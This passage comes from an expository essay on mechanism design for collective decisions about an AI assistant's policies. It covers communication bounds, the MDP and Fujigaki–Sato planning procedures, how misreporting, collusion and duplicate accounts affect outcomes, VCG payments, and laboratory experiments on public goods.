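numbers. Everyone except one person states how much each plan is worth to them compared with a baseline, and the last person picks the plan with the highest total. Nothing shorter works in every case. With m yes-or-no rules, K is 2ᵐ, so three people with 20 rules would need 2,097,150 numbers.

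The same reasoning gives much smaller counts if people's preferences have a simpler structure. For 20 rules, each person except the last would have to state:

| How the rules interact | Numbers per person |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 |
| Only in pairs | 210 |
| In any combination | 1,048,575 |

An operator can therefore save people a great deal of work by writing rules that they can judge separately. Where that isn't possible, it can try to identify the pairs of rules that interact and ask only about those. But it may overlook an interaction and settle on a policy that people would have wanted to change.

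The same problem arises if the center asks for approval instead of amounts. Suppose people either approve or disapprove of each configuration, and the center wants the one with the most approval. Segal shows that in a large group, the center needs about as much information as if everyone judged every configuration. With 20 rules, that is more than a million answers per person. Even if there are three people and the center only wants a configuration that at least two of them approve, whenever one exists, it needs at least 613,000 bits in the worst case.

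### What a language model can save

These bounds don't depend on how powerful the center's computer is. Nisan and Segal pointed out in 2006 that computers could already find the best allocation of hundreds of items once they had the bids, but bidders could not state their values for every combination of 40 items. A language model acting as the center is subject to the same bounds as a planning board, unless it already has some information about what people want.

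Prior knowledge can greatly reduce how much people typically have to say. If Ben values the free hour at $0 nine times out of ten, his first answer usually ends the ascending auction, and the average is at most 1.2 bits. Bisection always takes two bits, although the auction can still take three on an unusual night. Prior knowledge doesn't always help, even on average. Nisan and Segal proved that for some patterns of preferences, the average number of bits also grows exponentially with the number of items, but they did not claim that those patterns are realistic.

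A model that knew people well could also guess a good plan and ask them to confirm it. They would no longer have to search for a plan, but they would still have to verify it. This would help a lot in the checking example, where Ana, Ben and Chloe could confirm the plan in a single round if the model guessed 3 checks and the right personal prices. With 20 rules that might interact in any combination, the model might guess correctly, but proving it would require people to say more than they could.

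One of Segal's examples shows when the operator could skip verification. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 60% chance of valuing an improvement at $1 a month and otherwise doesn't care about it, and the improvement costs just under $500. If the operator buys it without asking anyone, the chance of a mistake is less than one in a billion. To verify the decision with Lindahl prices, the operator would need to identify 500 people willing to pay $1 each. Finding such a list even half the time would take at least 367 bits of communication, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of users. Segal calls the unverified decision coercion and suggests that it may explain why governments provide some public goods without asking what each person would pay.

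If the operator's estimate is wrong, the decision may be wrong too. If just 45% of users value the improvement, it is worth about $450, and the operator loses nearly $50 a month without receiving any answer that would reveal the mistake. The operator could probably discover it with little effort by asking 100 randomly chosen users. But the operator still wouldn't know which of the other 900 users value the improvement, and so wouldn't know whom to charge or compensate.

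A language model may also save communication by asking different kinds of questions. Every efficient procedure reveals prices, but the questions don't have to be about what people would choose at particular prices. Segal describes a problem for which price questions alone take exponentially more communication than a better-designed procedure. People can often describe a pattern in their preferences instead. Someone might say they would accept any policy that doesn't let the assistant recommend doses without asking the user's age. With 20 rules, they would be rejecting 262,144 configurations and accepting the other 786,432. An AI proxy, a language model that answers for one person, could then apply that statement to each new proposal.

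The worst-case bounds have to allow for people whose preferences follow no such pattern, but such people are probably rare, since nobody forms a million separate opinions. The greater danger is that the sentence leaves out exceptions its author hasn't thought of, such as an emergency with no time to ask about age.

Bits also don't measure how hard a question is to answer. Segal compares asking whether a value is above or below 1.5 with asking whether it is odd or even. Both answers take one bit, but the first is likely to be easier to give. A model that turns an abstract policy into a concrete choice could therefore make a procedure much less tiring, even if people answer just as many questions.

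## Making honest reports pay in each round

The convergence proofs and the counts of bits all assume that people answer honestly. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no mechanism in a standard exchange economy can always produce an efficient plan while also leaving nobody worse off for taking part and making honesty each person's best strategy whatever the others do. An operator who wants honesty therefore has to give up one of the other two. Hurwicz's economy had only private goods, but Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, notes that John Roberts found a similar example with public goods.

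A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a better check on medical answers costs $6 a month and is worth either $5 or $2 a month to each of two people, Ana and Ben. They should buy it unless both value it at $2. If Ana reports $2 and Ben reports $5, the operator can charge Ana at most $2, or she would be better off staying out. Now suppose the check is worth $5 to both. Ana could claim $2 and still get the check for at most $2, so the operator can't charge her more than $2 when she reports $5 without giving her a reason to lie. The same goes for Ben, so the operator collects at most $4 for a check that costs $6.

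*Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire 2026) quotes Hurwicz as attributing the difficulty "not to our lack of inventiveness, but to a fundamental conflict" between such aims. Asking people in rounds doesn't remove the conflict. A machine could collect all of each person's preferences once and then answer every round of the procedure for them. If honest answers were always best in the rounds, honesty toward the machine would always be best too, and Hurwicz's proof rules out a machine with that property. Economists call this argument the revelation principle.

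Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found that a mechanism can produce both honest reports and the right decision if the operator doesn't have to balance its budget. In the simplest version, each person pays the cost minus what everyone else says the project is worth to them. If the $6 check is worth $4 to Ana, $3 to Ben and $2 to Chloe, Ana pays $1, Ben pays nothing and Chloe receives $1. Ana's report can affect whether the group buys the check but not what she pays for it, so she has no reason to misstate its value. But the payments add up to zero, so the operator has to cover the full $6. The mechanism also requires that how much money people have doesn't affect what the check is worth to them.

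A later mechanism balances the budget by making honesty each person's best choice only on average, given what they expect others to report. Some people would then rather not take part. The Academy notes that if everyone has to consent, the chance of funding a public good can fall to zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that all could gain. An AI company can't easily drop the promise that nobody will lose, because its users can usually switch to a rival.

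### Settling for honesty one round at a time

Laffont and Maskin describe how planning theorists kept efficiency but settled for a weaker incentive requirement. The theorists assumed that people are myopic, meaning that each person reports whatever makes their utility rise fastest in the current round, without considering how the report will affect later rounds. A procedure is locally strategy-proof if, under this assumption, the truth is each person's best report in every round, whatever the others report.

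This assumption also makes the condition that Clarke and Groves needed hold within each round, even for people whose valuation of the good depends on their wealth. The reason, as Green and Laffont point out, is that a dollar is worth practically the same to a person before and after a very small change in the plan.

Myopia is plausible for a user who answers an occasional question about an assistant and then forgets about it, but less so for a company with thousands of employees on the system. Foresight and collusion need separate safeguards. But even myopic people have a reason to lie in the MDP procedure.

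### What misreporting does to the MDP procedure

In the answer-checking example, Ana, Ben and Chloe honestly report $6, $5 and $4 at zero checks. The gap is 9, and with equal surplus shares, each gains at a rate of 27. If Ana understates her value, she pays less per check, but the level rises more slowly and there is less surplus to share. With Ben and Chloe honest, she gains:

| Ana's report | Reported gap | Saved on payments | Share of surplus | Ana's gain |
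|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 (true) | 9.00 | 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| $5.00 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| $3.75 | 6.75 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| $2.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 28.3 |

Ana's best report is $3.75. It raises her gain by 3.4 and lowers Ben's and Chloe's by nearly 12 each. But Ben and Chloe can understate too. If everyone reports what is best for them given the others' reports, all three understate by $1.50. The reported gap is then 4.5, and each person gains only 13.5. If Ana alone returned to the truth, she would gain 12.

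The same calculation works for any number of people. Let G be the true gap and g the reported one. A person who understates by e and has a surplus share of δ gains

eg + δg².

Understating by a little more saves g per unit, but also lowers the reported gap, which costs e + 2δg. These balance when e = (1 − 2δ)g. Since the surplus shares add up to one, the n people together understate by (n − 2)g. The reported gap is therefore G − (n − 2)g, which means that

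g = G/(n − 1).

Misreporting thus divides the procedure's speed by n − 1, so the procedure takes twice as long with three people and 999 times as long with a thousand. But g is zero only when G is zero, so the procedure still stops only at an efficient plan. Malinvaud had suspected this, and Roberts (1979) proved in *Incentives in Planning Procedures for the Provision of Public Goods* that the MDP procedure converges to an efficient plan when people misreport in this way, only more slowly.

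An operator who was sure everyone was misreporting could multiply the speed by n − 1 to undo the delay, because a constant multiplier doesn't change anyone's best report. But if people reported honestly, each step would be n − 1 times as large as intended, and with a large group the level would overshoot by a wide margin.

Misreporting also changes who benefits. From the formula for e, a person with a surplus share of δ ends up with a fraction (1 − δ)/(n − 1) of the total gain. Suppose the operator tries to favor Ana by giving her half the surplus and the others a quarter each. Ana then does best by reporting truthfully, while Ben and Chloe each understate by $2.25. Ana gets only a quarter of the total gain, and the others get three eighths each. People with larger surplus shares end up with less of the gain because those with smaller shares have less to lose by misreporting. With a thousand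 people, nobody can get more than 1/999 of the gain, so the operator loses nearly all the power over the division that the surplus shares seemed to give it.

All this assumes that people arrive at these reports. Laffont and Maskin note that people would need to know each other's preferences or use trial and error, and Green and Laffont report that trial and error in steps is unstable. The formulas suggest how much this depends on group size. Suppose everyone starts out honest and repeatedly switches to their best reply to the others' last reports, while the center keeps the plan fixed. Ana, Ben and Chloe would understate by $2.25, then $1.13, then $1.69, and eventually settle at $1.50. Four people with equal shares would alternate forever between two sets of reports. With five or more, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, unless people changed their reports only part of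 the way each time.

A person who knows nothing about the others may prefer to be cautious, which is a reason to report honestly. Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin showed that truth is the maximin report, meaning the one with the best worst case. An honest person never loses, but someone who misreports by e in either direction could lose up to e²/4δ, depending on what the others report.

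Suppose the assistant already makes 2 checks. At that level, a little more checking is worth $4 per check to Ana, $3 to Ben and $2 to Chloe. Ana reports $3.25, which would be her best report if the others were honest. But Ben and Chloe report only $1.63 between them, and the number of checks starts to fall at a rate of about 1.1. Ana receives $3.25 in compensation for each check lost, but each is worth $4 to her. Even with her share of the surplus, she loses at a rate of 42 cents.

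This is a weak defense against lying. Such a loss requires others to report very low values, which a user has little reason to expect after watching the number of checks rise for several rounds. But the temptation to lie shrinks as the plan improves, because the best misreport is proportional to the gap, and it disappears once the gap is zero.

### Making truth the best report

Fujigaki and Sato (1981), in *Incentives in the Generalized MDP Procedure for the Provision of Public Goods*, removed the temptation by changing how fast the center moves. Their procedure sets the speed at

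dx/dt = a·g·|g|ⁿ⁻²,

where a is a positive constant. When the gap is positive, the speed is therefore proportional to the gap raised to the power n − 1. People still pay what they report for each increase, and they divide the surplus equally.

The exponent comes from balancing what a person saves by underreporting against what they lose. If the speed is gᵏ, the surplus is gᵏ⁺¹. An honest person who lowers their report by a tiny amount saves that amount times gᵏ. They lose nothing on the checks they miss, because they would have paid exactly what those checks were worth to them. But the surplus falls by (k + 1)gᵏ times the same amount, and they bear 1/n of that loss. The saving equals their share of the loss when k + 1 = n. In the MDP procedure, k is 1, so the two are equal only when there are two people. With three, Ana saves a dollar for every 67 cents of surplus she gives up.

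For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the speed is the square of the gap. At zero checks, with a equal to 1, the speed is 81, and Ana gains 243 by reporting her true value. Reporting $3.75, which worked so well for her before, now gains her only 205, and overstating her value at $7 gains her 233. These numbers are larger than before only because the procedure starts faster. Reporting her true value is still best for Ana whatever Ben and Chloe report, so she doesn't have to guess what they will do. Nobody loses along the way, the payments cover the cost, and the procedure still converges to 3 checks.

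Laffont and Maskin worked out what every smooth procedure of this kind must look like if its rules don't change over time. Raising a report must never slow the increase, and if it speeds the increase up, the person must pay for each bit of extra speed at the reported value that caused it. If Ana raises her report from $3 to $3.01, she pays about $3 per check for the extra speed. She therefore gains by raising her report until it reaches her true value, and loses by raising it further. The center can add any payment that doesn't depend on her own report.

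For the payments to balance, the speed must also satisfy

∂ⁿY/∂θ₁∂θ₂…∂θₙ = 0,

where Y is the speed and θᵢ is person i's report minus their share of the cost. In words, the speed can't contain a term in which everyone's reports multiply each other. If the speed is a power of the gap, this rules out powers above n − 1. Efficiency and the guarantee against losses rule out powers below n − 1, which leaves only Fujigaki and Sato's.

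The MDP procedure fails this test for three or more people. When the speed equals the gap, a payment that makes truth the best report can't contain the product of a person's own report and other people's reports. The MDP payment contains this product multiplied by 2δ − 1, where δ is the person's share of the surplus, so the product disappears only when δ is one half. At most two people can each have half the surplus, so with three or more people the product remains in at least one person's payment.

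Laffont and Maskin found many other procedures that pass, including some for three people that treat one of them differently from the other two. *On planning procedures which are locally strategy proof* (Champsaur and Rochet, 1983) later generalized these results. A designer has many rules to choose from, but all the smooth ones share a drawback.

### What honesty costs in speed

Raising a small number to a high power makes it tiny, so Fujigaki and Sato's procedure becomes very slow as the gap closes. If each additional check shrinks the gap by a constant amount, each halving of the gap takes 2ⁿ⁻² times as long as the one before, whereas in the MDP procedure every halving takes the same time.

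The table applies this to the three-person example. Both procedures would start at the same speed if everyone reported honestly. One unit of time is how long the MDP procedure takes to halve the gap with honest reports.

| Remaining gap | MDP, honest reports | MDP, everyone misreporting | Fujigaki–Sato |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| $2.25 | 2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| $1.13 | 3 | 6 | 10.1 |
| $0.56 | 4 | 8 | 21.6 |
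| $0.28 | 5 | 10 | 44.7 |

From the second halving of the gap on, the procedure that makes people honest is slower than the MDP procedure with everyone misreporting. This hardly matters for three people, who have 94% of the possible gain by the time the gap is down to $2.25 and could reasonably stop there. With ten people, the first halving takes 46 units of time, compared with 9 for the MDP procedure with everyone misreporting, and the second takes about 11,800. With a million users, the level would effectively never reach the optimum.

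A different smooth formula wouldn't help, because Laffont and Maskin's conditions require the speed near the optimum to shrink at least as fast as the gap to the power n − 1. This applies to every smooth procedure that meets all their conditions and keeps the same rules throughout.

An operator could change the rules between rounds, for example by using the last round's reports to predict the gap and setting the multiplier a so that the step will be a sensible size if the prediction is right. A myopic person would still be honest, because the operator fixes the multiplier before they answer. This might work well for three people, but with a thousand, a gap 1% larger than predicted would make the step about 20,000 times too large. People who thought one round ahead would also have a new reason to manipulate the prediction.

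For a large group, an older procedure looks more practical. In Green and Laffont's version, the level moves at a constant speed, upward if the reports add up to more than the cost and downward if they add up to less. Everyone pays a fixed share of the cost. People pay extra only when they are pivotal, meaning that the level would move the other way or stand still without their report. The extra payment equals what the change costs everyone else.

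If Ana, Ben and Chloe each pay $2 per check, the level rises steadily to 3 checks. Exaggerating does nothing for Ana at the start, since the level is already rising as fast as it can. After 2.5 checks, Ben and Chloe together would rather stop, so Ana is pivotal and pays for their combined loss. Her payments total 25 cents by the end, and the operator divides them equally among the three. Chloe wanted to stop at 2 checks, and the last one costs her 50 cents of the $2 she had gained. At 2.5 checks, she could reverse the direction with a false report, but she would have to pay Ana and Ben $2 per check to avoid a loss of 50 cents per check.

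This procedure reaches the optimum in a finite time, however many people take part. If it ran in rounds, the operator would have to shorten the steps near the end to avoid jumping back and forth across the optimum. Returning the pivotal payments slightly distorts people's incentives, because a pivotal person gets part of their own payment back. Green and Laffont argue that people in a large group will ignore this. The operator could instead destroy the money, and Green and Laffont show that under some conditions the loss per person shrinks as the group grows.

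The drawback is that some people can end up worse off than they started. Dan, who gets only a costly delay from each check, would also have to pay his share of the bill, and his part of the returned payments might not make up for it. An operator therefore has to choose between a procedure that protects everyone but works only for a few participants and one that works for many but can leave some of them worse off. The first might suit three companies that jointly commission a model. For a policy that covers millions of users, only the second seems workable, and the operator would have to defend the losses as fair.

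### Giving up control over the division

Fujigaki and Sato's procedure has another drawback. The saving from a lie cancels the lost surplus only if everyone has the same share, so the center can't use unequal shares to steer the plan. Sato says the procedure is not neutral, unlike Groves's mechanisms. Starting from zero checks, Ana, Ben and Chloe each gain $4.50 a month, even if the operator would prefer a different split.

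Many users might consider that an advantage, since they have little reason to trust an AI company with a setting that decides who gains most from a policy. But it also stops the company from using the surplus to help people who fare badly under the current behavior.

Sato looked for a way to restore the center's choice by asking for less honesty. His condition, which he calls aggregate correct revelation, requires only that the reports add up to the true total. Individual reports can be wrong as long as the errors cancel. The center needs nothing more than the total to find the right level, just as a shop can order the right amount of bread without knowing who will buy each loaf. Sato (2012), in *Nonmyopia and incentives in the piecewise linearized MDP procedures with variable step-sizes*, describes a family of procedures that meet the condition. They keep Fujigaki and Sato's speed but allow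 unequal surplus shares. When everyone gives their best reply to the others, a person with a share of δ understates by

(1 − nδ)G/(n − 1).

These errors add up to zero. If Ana gets half the surplus and Ben and Chloe get a quarter each, then at zero checks Ana reports $8.25 instead of $6, Ben reports $3.88 instead of $5, and Chloe reports $2.88 instead of $4. The total is still $15, so the center sees the true gap of 9.

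If people report this way, fixed shares give the center less choice over how to divide the gain than Sato suggests by calling these procedures neutral. Substituting the reports into the payment rule shows that Ana gets a quarter of the gain, as she did when people misreported in the MDP procedure. The fraction is again (1 − δ)/(n − 1), so with three people the center can't give anyone more than half the gain, even by setting their official share at zero. People also need to know the true gap to work out their best reports, which brings back the guesswork that Fujigaki and Sato had eliminated.

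An operator who wants to favor Ana can do so more simply by paying her before the first round. Because the payment doesn't depend on any report, reporting honestly is still best for everyone, and the procedure can then divide the later gains equally. But someone has to fund the payment, and the guarantee against losses protects them only after they have paid.

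## Guarding against foresight, collusion and confusion

The procedures that make honesty the best strategy do so for people who look only one round ahead, act alone and understand the rules. But a company that relies on an assistant, or an AI proxy answering for a user, could plan its answers many rounds ahead. Friends could coordinate their answers, and many users will never work out which answer serves them best.

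### Planning for the final outcome

*Strategic Behavior in Decentralized Planning Procedures* (Laroque and Champsaur, 1982) studies the MDP procedure when people consider how their reports will affect the plan over a whole period. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own reports. As the period gets longer, every such equilibrium approaches a Lindahl equilibrium, so the plan is close to efficient, but the center loses any significant influence over who gains.

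The answer-checking example suggests why. Suppose Ben and Chloe's reports add up to $3 per check. A check costs $6, so the level rises only if Ana reports more than $3. If she reports $4, it rises at a speed of 1, and she pays $3.67 per check after receiving a third of the surplus. If she reports $3.10, it rises a tenth as fast, but she pays only $3.07. A patient person prefers to pay less and wait longer. When everyone does this, the center has almost no surplus to divide.

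Each person then pays something close to a personal price. That price has to stay steady, because if checks were cheaper for Ana in some months, she would buy only in those months. Each person stops wanting more checks when one more is worth exactly their price, which makes the plan a Lindahl equilibrium.

Suppose the operator tries to give Ana the whole surplus. With honest reports, she would gain $13.50 a month and the others nothing. The table shows what happens if all three instead plan their reports in advance and care only about the final plan. Honest reports would close 95% of the gap in one unit of time.

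| Length of the period | Final number of checks | Ana's monthly gain | Ben's and Chloe's monthly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | $1.62 | $4.86 each |
| 10 | 2.81 | $3.96 | $4.75 each |
| 100 | 2.98 | $4.44 | $4.53 each |

All three gains approach $4.50, whatever surplus shares the operator sets. Over a short period the shares still affect the gains, but they again hurt the person the operator meant to favor.

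In *Myopic Versus Intertemporal Manipulation in Decentralized Planning Procedures*, Laroque and Rochet (1983) studied far-sighted people who exchange private goods. They found that when the procedure has no end date, a Nash equilibrium exists only if the starting plan is already efficient. The checking example again suggests a reason. However slowly people plan to move, each could save a little by moving even more slowly. But if everyone waits forever, the plan never improves, and somebody would gain by getting it started. An operator should therefore announce a closing date that is late enough for most of the improvement to happen.

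Participants with foresight can also gain when the center sends prices. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, give an example that we can read as two people dividing one hour of computing time. Each wants the whole hour, and getting a fraction z costs them (1 − z)². If both answer honestly, the price settles at 1 and each gets half an hour, at a total cost of 3/4 including the payment. If one person asks for a third of an hour in every round, whatever the price, the price settles at 2/3 and their total cost falls to 2/3. The other person gains even more, from a lower price and a larger share, so neither has a reason to complain. The seller's revenue falls by a third.

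All these results assume that people know a lot about each other or have had time to learn it. Most users don't know what a million others want, but a few large customers negotiating over a shared model might know this about each other.

### Acting in groups

Collusion is a problem even when people look only one round ahead. Laffont and Maskin proved that no smooth procedure can stop only at efficient plans and also make honest reporting the best choice for every group as well as every individual. In their setup, a group can judge its reports by its members' combined gain.

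A group of two is enough to prove it. If honesty is best for Ana on her own, a tiny change in her report doesn't affect her own gain. For the pair to have no reason to lie either, the change must not affect Ben's gain, whatever value he places on a check. But Ben's gain grows with that value at a rate equal to the speed at which the level rises, so if Ana's report never affects his gain, it can't affect the speed. The same argument applies to every pair, so the speed can't depend on anyone's report. The level would then rise or fall at the same rate forever, and the procedure could not stop at an efficient plan.

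The theorem doesn't cover how much harm a group can do. In Fujigaki and Sato's procedure, collusion can unexpectedly benefit someone outside the group more than its members. At zero checks, honest reports give Ana, Ben and Chloe a gain of 243 each. Ana and Ben do best as a pair by each overstating their value by $4.50. The level then rises four times as fast, and their gains double to 486 each, while Chloe, who is still honest, gains 1,944.

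But reaching three checks faster doesn't increase their total value to the group, which is $13.50 a month after costs. If Ana and Ben keep choosing the reports that are best for them at each moment, they end up with $2.25 a month each, half of what honesty would have given them, and Chloe gets $9. Their collusion succeeds in every round but leaves them worse off overall, so a pair that looked further ahead wouldn't do this. The more immediate danger for an operator working in rounds is that a step four times too large could overshoot the best level.

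Sato proposed limiting the speed. His piecewise procedure follows the earlier formula when the reported gap is small and moves at a constant speed when it is large. The procedure isn't smooth where it switches between the two, so Laffont and Maskin's theorem doesn't apply. Sato concludes that the procedure is proof against coalitions because nobody can make their gain infinite.

The piecewise procedure prevents runaway exaggeration by limiting what a group can gain, but a pair can still do better by exaggerating than by being honest. Suppose the constant speed takes over at a reported gap of $1, and the true gap is 50 cents. If Ana and Ben each overstate by 25 cents, the reported gap rises to $1 and their gains double, as they did without the limit.

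If the center knows who is colluding, it can treat each group as one unit. That could work for a company whose employees all have accounts, but not for people who coordinate in a private chat.

### One person with several accounts

Fujigaki and Sato's procedure divides the surplus equally among the participants, so it has to count them. Suppose Ana opens a second account and reports half her value from each. The total of the reports is still correct, but her two accounts now receive half the surplus. Her monthly gain rises from $4.50 to $6.75, while Ben's and Chloe's gains each fall to about $3.38. With ten accounts, she would get $11.25 of the $13.50 monthly surplus.

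Extra accounts also slow the procedure, just as extra people do. If Ana had ten accounts and the others had one each, every halving of the gap would take 1,024 times as long as the one before.

Under the MDP procedure, the owner of a fake account could also claim the $6.71 a month that Dan receives for putting up with delays, and would keep all of it.

To deter people from opening multiple accounts, an operator could limit participation to paying subscribers, so that each extra account costs money, or check people's identities. Charging excludes people who can't pay, and identity checks require participants to give up some privacy. Without either measure, the operator can't promise that reporting honestly is in people's interest, because the proofs assume one report from each person.

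### Paying for the effect on others

An operator can remove the advantage of foresight by asking only once. The best-known way to do this while encouraging honest answers is to use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. In one common version, the center asks each person what every possible level is worth to them and picks the level with the highest total value after costs. As in Green and Laffont's procedure, each person pays a share of the cost, in this case an equal share, plus whatever their presence costs the others.

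If everyone reports honestly, the center chooses 3 checks and each person pays $6. Ana again pays an extra 25 cents for moving the level from 2.5 checks to 3. Without Chloe, the others would have preferred 3.5, so she now pays an extra 25 cents too. Ben's presence doesn't change the level, so he pays nothing extra. If Ana exaggerated enough to get 3.5 checks, her payment would rise by about 38 cents more than the extra half check was worth to her.

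The operator now has $18.50 for checks that cost $18, and it can't safely refund the 50 cents to the group. Some people can also end up worse off than with no plan, as in Green and Laffont's procedure. And everyone has to describe their values in full, which asking in rounds was meant to avoid.

Tanaka and colleagues show that an operator can keep the rounds by running an ordinary iterative procedure and then charging Groves payments based on the result. As long as the others follow the procedure, each person does best by following it too, even if they can plan every round in advance. After a limited number of rounds the payments are only approximate, but more rounds can make the gain from cheating as small as the operator likes. The paper also proves that if people's costs could follow any quadratic formula, only Groves payments give this guarantee. An operator who wants it in rounds therefore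 has the same budget problem as one who asks only once.

Collusion does more damage here than in gradual procedures. Suppose a stricter refusal policy costs nothing to provide and is worth $1 a month each to Ana and Ben, but would cost Chloe $5 a month. If everyone reported honestly, the operator would reject it. If Ana and Ben each claim that it is worth $10, the operator adopts it. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have outweighed Chloe's loss. Ana could do the same alone with two accounts.

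Green and Laffont found that the gain from colluding approaches zero as a group becomes very large. But if people can claim any amount, two colluders could succeed in a group of any size by making claims large enough to outweigh everyone else's losses. An operator can limit claims to, say, $10. If 1,000 people would lose $5 each, colluders would need more than 500 accounts to impose the policy for free. Such a limit would stop a group of friends, but perhaps not somebody who creates accounts automatically. It would also prevent anyone with more than $10 at stake from reporting the full amount.

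### The extra communication that honesty requires

The minimum amount people must communicate had been calculated for honest people. In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) asked how much this minimum rises when people need an incentive to be honest.

In the earlier example of a free hour of computing time, Ana could state her value and Ben could then say who should get the hour. That is enough to give it to the right person, but not to make Ana honest. Ana should pay almost nothing for the hour if Ben values it at nothing, and about $2 if he values it at $2. When she claims $3, he lets her have it in both cases, so the center can't tell which price to charge. Fadel and Segal show that no payments can fix this procedure, so the center has to ask Ben for more information than it needs to allocate the hour.

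They also proved that if honest people need to communicate b bits, selfish people need at most 2ᵇ − 1, so a 20-bit procedure would take up to 1,048,575 bits. The limit holds because each person could write down in advance how they would answer at every point the procedure might reach, and the center could use those instructions to work out both the plan and suitable payments.

Whether so much extra communication could be needed depends on how much people know. In one of Fadel and Segal's examples, an expert has information that a manager needs. In the shortest procedure, the manager announces a goal and the expert says how to reach it, but an expert who knows the goal can slant the advice. To get an honest answer, the manager has to hide the goal and have the expert report almost everything, which makes the amount of communication grow exponentially.

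Fadel and Segal left open whether the extra communication could grow as fast when honesty has to be best even for someone who knows everyone else's information. Two papers settled this independently at the end of 2020. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, constructed a rule for two people whose outcome takes few bits to find but whose payments take exponentially more. One person reports a simple value, while the other has a complicated private rule that determines the outcome, and the payment depends on nearly all of that rule. The same can happen in an auction that aims only for the most valuable allocation, although Fadel and Segal had found that honesty requires little extra communication for such goals when people's possible values are limited enough.

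Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, found a similar gap. They also found that, for some rules, making honesty the best choice whatever others do takes exponentially more communication than making it the best choice when the others are honest.

These are worst cases, constructed to be difficult, and Dobzinski and Ron also found a way around many of them. The exact payment can depend on what would have happened at every lower value a person might have reported. The center can instead pick one of those values at random, find out what would have happened there, and set a payment that is right on average. This keeps the extra communication manageable in a wide range of settings, but it works only for people who don't mind the risk of paying too much on a particular occasion. The MDP procedure and its relatives avoid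 the problem more simply, because the same reports set both the level and the payments.

### What people did in laboratories

Even when honesty is people's best strategy, they may not answer honestly if they can't tell that it is. Economists have tested this by paying groups to make decisions about an artificial public good. The experimenter assigns how much the good is worth to each participant, and therefore knows the true values.

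Without special payments, people start fairly generous and then learn to free ride. In *Public Goods*, a survey of experiments on this, Ledyard (1993) concluded that contributions begin about halfway between the free-riding level and the efficient one, then decline with repetition. In an early experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott, groups earned 50% of the possible gain in the first round and 9% by the fifth.

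The economist Vernon Smith tested auctions that came closer to a planning procedure. People revised their bids for a public good until the bids settled, and the group bought the good only if everyone consented. Requiring everyone's consent protects each person from a bad plan, but it also lets anyone hold out for a better deal. Requiring unanimity would be unworkable in a large group. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, they would all agree about once in 23,000 attempts.

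*Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) provides the broadest comparison, covering five mechanisms. Twenty groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology each used one mechanism for 50 rounds, with four groups per mechanism. The students knew only their own values, but could use a calculator to see how any combination of messages would affect their own earnings.

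| Mechanism | What each person pays | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | The cost of the amount they add | Settled at far too little of the good |
| Proportional tax | An equal share of the cost | Didn't reliably settle; too much of the good |
| Groves–Ledyard | An equal share, adjusted by a penalty for differing from the others' average | Settled close to the efficient plan |
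| Walker | A personal price that depends on two other people's messages | Didn't settle; often no better than having none of the good |
| VCG | An equal share, plus the cost of their presence to others | Most efficient of the five |

Walker's mechanism looks best in theory but did poorly when students used it. Its only equilibrium is a Lindahl plan, which leaves nobody worse off and balances the budget. A group with none of the public good would have had 71% of the highest possible total. In 38 of the 50 rounds, Walker's groups did not do significantly better than that, and in four they did significantly worse. The students mostly chose what would have been best against the average of the others' last five messages. Such corrections overshoot under Walker's rules. If all five people chose the best response to the previous round's messages, an error shared by the whole group would be four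 times as large in the next round.

The Groves–Ledyard mechanism settled because its penalty discourages large corrections. When four students asked for the same amount, a fifth who asked for one unit more paid a penalty of 40 francs (the experiment's currency), compared with typical earnings of around 300 francs a round. Chen and Tang (1998), in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, also found this mechanism much more efficient than Walker's. They concluded that good incentives and a balanced budget are not enough, because people learn the right answer only if wrong ones cost them a noticeable amount.

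The VCG groups did well even though many students lied. Only 54% of reports were completely truthful (59% in the last ten rounds), and at least one of a group's five members lied in every one of the 200 rounds. But each report consisted of two numbers, and many false pairs led to the same level of the good as the true pair. Most students who lied chose a pair close to one of these, so their lies did little harm. The values Healy chose also made the test easy, since honest reports would have wasted less than 1% of the possible total on surplus payments.

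People are less honest when a lie usually makes no difference to them. In an earlier experiment that Healy describes, 20 people faced a yes-or-no decision with VCG payments. Only 10% of their reports were truthful, and 13 of them never reported their true value. People who exaggerate in a yes-or-no decision usually get the same result as those who tell the truth, so they learn little from experience. Another experiment, with groups of two, compared a yes-or-no decision with one where every lie cost something. When every lie cost something, 81% told the truth, but only half the pairs did in the yes-or-no version.

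The students tended to react to recent rounds, which is closer to the short-sighted behavior that planning theorists assumed than to Laroque and Champsaur's long-range plans. But they were students playing for 40 to 50 cents a decision, and none of these five mechanisms was the MDP procedure.

Confusion, at least, can be partly cured. When researchers repeated the yes-or-no experiment and gave people a table showing what each answer would earn them, truthful reports rose to 47%. An AI system could give users the same help by working out the consequences of each answer before they send it. This would help dishonest users just as much, so an operator should offer it only under rules where users can't gain by lying.

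## Running a procedure without payments

Most AI systems can't charge people for the values they hold or compensate those who lose out. Without payments, an operator is much less able to reward honesty. Suppose five users vote on three refusal policies. Two favor the strict policy, two the lenient one, and Ana the one in between. She prefers the strict policy to the lenient one, so she does best by breaking the tie with a vote for the strict policy instead of her favorite.

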